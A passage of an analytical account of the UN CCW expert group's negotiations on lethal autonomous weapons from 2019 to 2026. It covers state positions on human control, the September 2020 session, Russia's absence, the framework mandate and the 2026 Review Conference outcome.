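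| States must still determine the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires | The United States denied that IHL requires "human control" as such; the nine-state group wanted people to be able to intervene |
| States need national measures to ensure lawful use | Chile thought national measures could not replace international rules |
| Article 36 reviews must pay particular attention to what is unusual about these technologies | The United States does not accept Article 36 as customary law; Chile and Switzerland found national reviews opaque and technically difficult |
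| The CCW remains the appropriate framework | Austria invited all states to a separate meeting in Vienna the day after the September session |

The third point is the most important and the least settled. The phrase "involvement or control" is broad enough to cover both the American position and that of the nine, and the point only commits states to more work. Just Security called the agreement on the law generic and the underlying positions "seemingly irreconcilable".

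The commentaries could hardly have produced more, because governments writing them did not have to make concessions or respond to each other's papers, and Kārkliņš did not need their consent to his summary. In August 2019, by contrast, delegations had to accept or refuse particular words, and "human control" was dropped.

Written commentaries had advantages over speeches. The American paper offered draft conclusions that the Group could have adopted, setting out separate duties for designers, lawyers and commanders in more detail than a delegate can usefully read aloud. Mauritius and Poland sent papers although neither took part in September. The joint commentary also showed that European and Latin American governments could agree on a text. But the Group had no session at which to negotiate over these papers.

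### The September session

Gjorgjinski allowed a round of general statements, which he had dropped in March 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 36 speakers on the first day. On the Wednesday, Kārkliņš presented his paper as former chair, and twenty delegations and organisations responded. Gjorgjinski then proposed to appoint "friends of the chair", delegates who would hold informal consultations for him. He also suggested separate legal, technological and military work streams, but none began that year.

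The phrase "human control", which was missing from the 2019 report, was now in common use. Of the 46 states that spoke, Human Rights Watch counted at least 30 that used it and at least 16 that referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced. Those counts do not support the claim by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, that almost all states agreed on preserving meaningful human control. France, India, Japan and the Netherlands all spoke of human control while opposing treaty negotiations at that stage, so a government's use of the phrase did not reliably show what it wanted done. The United Kingdom and the United States preferred the term "human-machine teaming".

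States that used the phrase also disagreed about what people should control. Most meant the weapon, especially when it selects and engages targets, but Mexico and Sweden meant the use of force. Human Rights Watch favours control over the use of force because it would also cover police operations and any future technology, and because many people and machines are now involved in choosing a target. However, a rule about the weapon is probably easier to turn into a design requirement.

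Pakistan wanted meaningful human control "at all stages and times", and Argentina wanted a person to be able to abort the operation at any point. France listed sufficient communication links as one of six measures for human-machine interaction. Eight states, including France, supported limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

Human Rights Watch also counts at least 13 states, including France, Pakistan and Turkey, as objecting to the use of autonomous weapons against people. Elsewhere it describes the same 13 as worried about delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. That is a weaker position, because a government can insist that a person make the decision to kill and still accept a weapon that finds its human target by itself.

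The Group made little progress on definitions, less than on any other subject according to the Netherlands. Germany and Ireland argued that lethality should not define these weapons, because it depends on how a system is used and not on the system itself. Austria, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States agreed. According to Bruun, views also converged on treating autonomy as a spectrum, basing any definition on human control, and wording it so that new technology would not make it outdated. States still disagreed on whether they needed a working definition. Russia, which had raised objections in 2019, was absent.

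The debate on predictability was more practical. Switzerland and the NAM feared that autonomy would make it harder for a user to foresee what an attack would do, and Austria argued that IHL depends on being able to estimate those effects. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States proposed risk assessments, better training and more legal advisers. These measures help less with a weapon that continues to learn after testing, because it may not behave in the field as it did in tests. This was one of Argentina's reasons for wanting to restrict self-learning. Argentina also wanted operators to be able to explain a system's errors afterwards, and at least 12 states spoke in favour of such explainability.

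### Russia's empty seat

Russia had missed Gjorgjinski's informal consultations in 2019, but this was its first absence from a formal session of the Group. Just Security found no public explanation for it. On the last day, Chile's delegate said that "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". Because the Group decided by consensus, Russia could later block anything the other states agreed on that week.

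In a paper of 13 April 2021 on the status of the 2020 meetings, Russia rejected the hybrid format and insisted that the September session had "no official status", as Human Rights Watch reports. Russia had a procedural case, since a body that works by consensus should presumably agree by consensus on how it meets. But the other three governments that had criticised remote meetings took part.

Bruun thinks some states, Russia in particular, may have deliberately used the argument over formalities to halt the process. This would fit Russia's conduct in 2019, although a government that only wanted to stop the talks had little reason to send a commentary. The argument contributed to the late postponement of the annual meeting planned for 11–13 November. The parties did not agree on dates, a programme and office holders for 2021 until April of that year, when they did so in writing.

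The September session had taken no decisions, so the Russian paper mainly called into question the official status of the debate. Gjorgjinski issued his summary of the debate on 19 April, six days after the paper, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The dispute affected the commentaries less, because a government's written position does not depend on whether a meeting was official. Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the Belgian ambassador who took over as chair in 2021, could draw on all of them, including Russia's.

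## The normative and operational framework

For 2020 and 2021, the CCW parties asked the Group for recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. Opponents and supporters of a treaty could both use the phrase to describe what they wanted. Bruun reports that in September 2020 Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that a treaty would be counterproductive and that the Group should develop such a framework instead. That same week, Mary Wareham, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said of a new treaty that "it is the normative framework".

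Both sides' readings fit the words. A norm can be a legal rule or an expected standard of conduct, and "operational" could cover anything from military doctrine to a checklist for engineers. The framework could even be existing law, which would then only need explaining. So every government could accept the mandate without giving up its preferred outcome, and each kept its veto over the Group's recommendations.

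The military powers may also have accepted it because a vague mandate kept autonomous weapons in a forum where Russia and the United States could block a decision. Austria and Ireland had just taken another subject, explosive weapons in populated areas, outside the CCW. Acheson reported that the first consultation on a political declaration was due on 18 November 2019, three days after the CCW parties finished their annual meeting.

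### The options

Gjorgjinski listed the competing proposals in the 2019 summary that the United Nations published with the Group's report. A binding treaty could be a new CCW protocol or a separate agreement, and could contain prohibitions, regulations, positive obligations (duties to act, such as keeping a person in control) or a mixture. Some states also wanted a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime.

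The Campaign counted 30 states in favour of a ban by late October 2019, with Namibia the latest to join. Wareham and Kantack recorded that Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Pakistan and others repeated the call in November. China was on the list but wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. Supporters often cited how fast the technology was developing. Colombia wanted binding rules before anyone could field such a weapon, and Pakistan did not want advances in artificial intelligence to outpace regulation, according to Human Rights Watch.

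In November, Ireland, Italy and Switzerland spoke in favour of a political declaration, which France and Germany had also promoted. The declaration could build on the guiding principles and lead to a code of conduct. Governments do not have to ratify a declaration, so it is quicker to adopt than a treaty and presumably easier for a military power to sign, but nobody can enforce it. France could support one and still appear on the Campaign's list of states opposed to new international law.

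A non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice was proposed in 2019, modelled on the Montreux Document of 2008, which deals with private military and security companies in armed conflict. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* cites Portugal and the United Kingdom in a later discussion, in December 2021, of the value of such a compendium. Palestine and the Philippines worried that it would make existing law seem sufficient. States also disagreed about how much human involvement the law requires, so the compilers would have had to take sides or leave out the most important point.

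A more modest option was to improve weapons reviews. States would share good practice and perhaps report to an annual review mechanism under the CCW. The U.S. government favoured sharing, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It wanted reviewers to use realistic tests to understand a weapon's likely effects in different settings, and to advise designers on how to reduce harm to civilians. Such reviews could improve a weapon before anyone used it, but each state would still be reviewing its own weapons.

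Finally, some states thought no further legal measures were necessary. In November, Russia and the United States still held this view and opposed both a binding instrument and new political measures. The Campaign also lists Australia, France, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom as opponents of new law. Gjorgjinski noted that the options were not mutually exclusive. The United States, for example, opposed new law but supported better reviews and shared good practice.

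### The dispute over "development"

In August 2019 the Group agreed to work on the "clarification" and "consideration" of aspects of the framework. It could not agree to add "development" and left that decision to the annual meeting. A government that thinks the law is sufficient can clarify or consider the framework for years without conceding anything, but agreeing to develop it would suggest that something is missing.

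Gjorgjinski did not name the delegations that resisted the word "development". Russia, which opposed any new instrument, had reason to resist it, and the Campaign described Russia as the most notable of the military powers holding up the talks. Gjorgjinski reported in his summary "strong momentum toward consensus" on including the word. He urged the parties to accept it and called the full wording "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options".

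Most states that spoke on the issue in November supported him, and the parties included the word. They told the Group to base its recommendations on the guiding principles, its earlier conclusions and further work on legal, technological and military aspects.

This was a small gain for the states that wanted new rules. They could now answer a procedural objection by pointing out that the mandate allowed the Group to develop the framework. But the Group was to develop only "aspects" of it, and could only make recommendations. Russia could accept this wording and later reject every rule proposed under it. Acheson shared the Campaign's view that the goal was "convoluted and ambiguous".

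### Gjorgjinski's design

Gjorgjinski tried to distinguish the normative part of the framework from the operational part. The normative part would set boundaries on the acceptable types and degrees of autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets. The operational part would collect good practice for designing, deploying and using weapons that stayed within those boundaries.

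Gjorgjinski left open how to write the boundaries. The Group had discussed two methods. One would require direct human control and list exceptions, so State B would need an exception for its radar-hunting munition, which nobody can call off after launch. The other would require "meaningful" human control and list prohibitions, so State B could argue that its planning before launch was meaningful control and that no prohibition covered the weapon. The second method would shift some of the burden from the state that wants to use the weapon to the states that want to stop it.

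The design was sensible, but the Group could not collect good practice "within" a boundary until it had drawn one, which was the harder task. Gjorgjinski, who had described autonomy as a matter of degree, wanted the Group to draw boundaries only "if possible".

The same difficulty came up in 2021. Following a proposal from France and Germany, Pecsteen de Buytswerve suggested prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that regulators could separate the two by their level of autonomy.

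Gjorgjinski also proposed a timetable, in fractions because the Group had left the annual meeting to decide the number of days. Two-fifths of the official days would go to legal, technological and military study in 2020. Three-fifths would go to the framework in 2021, with the last fifth of the total reserved for negotiation alone.

States broadly agreed in November that seven days of talks in 2019 had been too few. They granted ten days for 2020 and ten to twenty for 2021.

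| Total over two years | Study in 2020 | Framework in 2021 | Part of 2021 for negotiation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 days | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 30 days | 12 | 18 | 6 |

Gjorgjinski's plan would have given the study phase 10 days if the Group met for 25 days in total, or 12 if it met for the maximum of 30. The 10 days scheduled for 2020 therefore matched the plan for a 25-day total and were only two days short for a 30-day total. The pandemic then reduced the 2020 meetings to five days. The Group eventually met for 25 days in total, so the study phase had half the time the plan would have given it.

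The Group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year. That was five more than the plan would have allotted to the framework, so a shortage of days does not explain why the Group failed to agree. The timing was a bigger problem. All 20 days fell between August and December, and the Review Conference opened on 13 December, so governments had little time to study a draft and send new instructions.

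### First attempts in September 2020

On 24 September 2020, Chile presented the Group with a list of what it saw as common points. The list included the need for legally binding rules. It also stated that the use of LAWS is subject to IHL, international criminal law, human rights law and the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience also apply.

Most states welcomed Chile's effort to find common ground, but not all accepted the list. Full agreement was unlikely because the main dispute was over whether to have binding rules, and delegations had disagreed in 2019 about the relevance of human rights law and criminal law.

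The idea for Gjorgjinski's three work streams also dated from 2019. Many delegations that year saw a use for separate legal, technological and military streams, with ethics considered in all of them. They could not agree on the details and agreed instead to devote official meeting days to each subject. In 2020 the United States supported his proposal for work between sessions and wanted that work to be as inclusive as possible.

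The same states were still arguing about whether to begin treaty talks. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica said it was time, with the Review Conference little more than a year away. France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States disagreed.

The American delegation argued that "form must follow function", meaning that the Group should settle the substance before deciding what kind of document to put it in. Kārkliņš had made the same point when he presented his paper. The delegation added that, because the technology was changing quickly, a treaty might lock in conclusions that soon became obsolete. It preferred to elaborate the guiding principles, for example by clarifying what IHL requires and cataloguing risks and ways to reduce them. It also rejected the view that the principles were only meant to guide the Group's own work.

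Wareham replied that the alternatives to a treaty, compiling existing law or publishing best practices for weapons reviews, were premature because states still doubted whether that law was sufficient. She said states should find another forum if the Review Conference could not launch treaty negotiations.

The American worry that rules will become obsolete is convincing for a rule that names a particular technology, but much less so for a rule about what a commander must know or be able to stop. "Form must follow function" is a reasonable way to order the work, although a state that opposes a treaty can repeat it at every session to put off negotiations. Wareham was right that nobody can neatly compile law whose meaning is in dispute. Delegations would have had the same dispute in treaty negotiations, but there they would at least have had to agree on a text.

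### The April 2021 summary

Gjorgjinski's summary of 19 April 2021 covered the September debate and the 30 written submissions that preceded it. He described a widely held view that the law requires some human role, whether "control, involvement or judgement", when armed forces use weapons. He also saw "an emerging consensus" that fully autonomous weapons "beyond human control" cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law.

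The second claim goes further than anything in his 2019 summary, but it is a smaller advance than it seems because few governments would defend a weapon beyond human control. They disagreed about what counts as human control. State B would say that a commander who chose the area, the time and the target list had been in control throughout. The words "involvement or judgement" in the first claim were also compatible with the American position.

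According to Bruun, France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued later that year that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement. Russia had not taken part in the September debate, so Gjorgjinski's "emerging consensus" could not have drawn on Russian statements there.

Other passages had barely changed since 2019. In both summaries Gjorgjinski wrote that the use of force must reflect "human agency and human intention", and that several delegations considered limits on a weapon's duration and range relevant to whether its use is lawful. Human Rights Watch quotes these passages as part of the record of the September meeting, but they are better evidence of continuity in opinion than of change.

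*Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compares what states said in September 2020 with a treaty outline the two organisations had prepared for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The outline includes a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, and positive obligations for weapons that remain legal. It would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and weapons that identify people from sensor data such as heat, weight or sound.

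Chile proposed banning weapons that people cannot control. Cuba wanted stricter rules for machines with greater autonomy and lethality, and Sri Lanka said the guiding principles were never meant to be the regulatory framework.

Human Rights Watch holds that requiring meaningful human control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it, and infers that a state calling for control implicitly supports a ban. The inference holds if the state means a legal duty, but not if it sees control as good military practice. Several of the governments that spoke of human control in September opposed negotiations.

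Human Rights Watch also concludes that a majority of CCW states parties agreed on the need for a treaty. A majority of the 125 parties is 63, but only 56 states attended in September and 46 spoke. The conclusion can be true only if Human Rights Watch counted governments that spoke through a group, such as the NAM, or on other occasions. The record better supports the narrower conclusion that states that already wanted a treaty increasingly agreed it should ban some weapons and regulate others.

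### From 2021 to 2026

In 2021 most delegations wanted "human control" in the recommendations, but others, including Canada, Israel and the United States, opposed it. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the Group could not agree on its report to the Review Conference. The conference gave it ten more days in 2022 and kept the phrase "normative and operational framework". In 2023 the parties asked instead for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which again let each government imagine the outcome it preferred. After 30 days of meetings over three years, the Group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a characterisation of LAWS, which the Group had lacked in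 2020, and a requirement of "control and human judgment", close to the "control and judgement" of the 2019 report. Some of the drafting came from the guiding principles. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the March 2026 draft repeated the idea in principle (b) that accountability cannot pass to machines and, like principle (d), referred to a "chain of human command and control". The Group also recommended the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the proviso it had attached to the principles in 2018. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

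In November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference tasked the Group with elaborating an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not start treaty negotiations. Jurist reports that states will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how "negotiate" became "elaborate" in the early hours of the last night and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared, reportedly after Russian objections. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.
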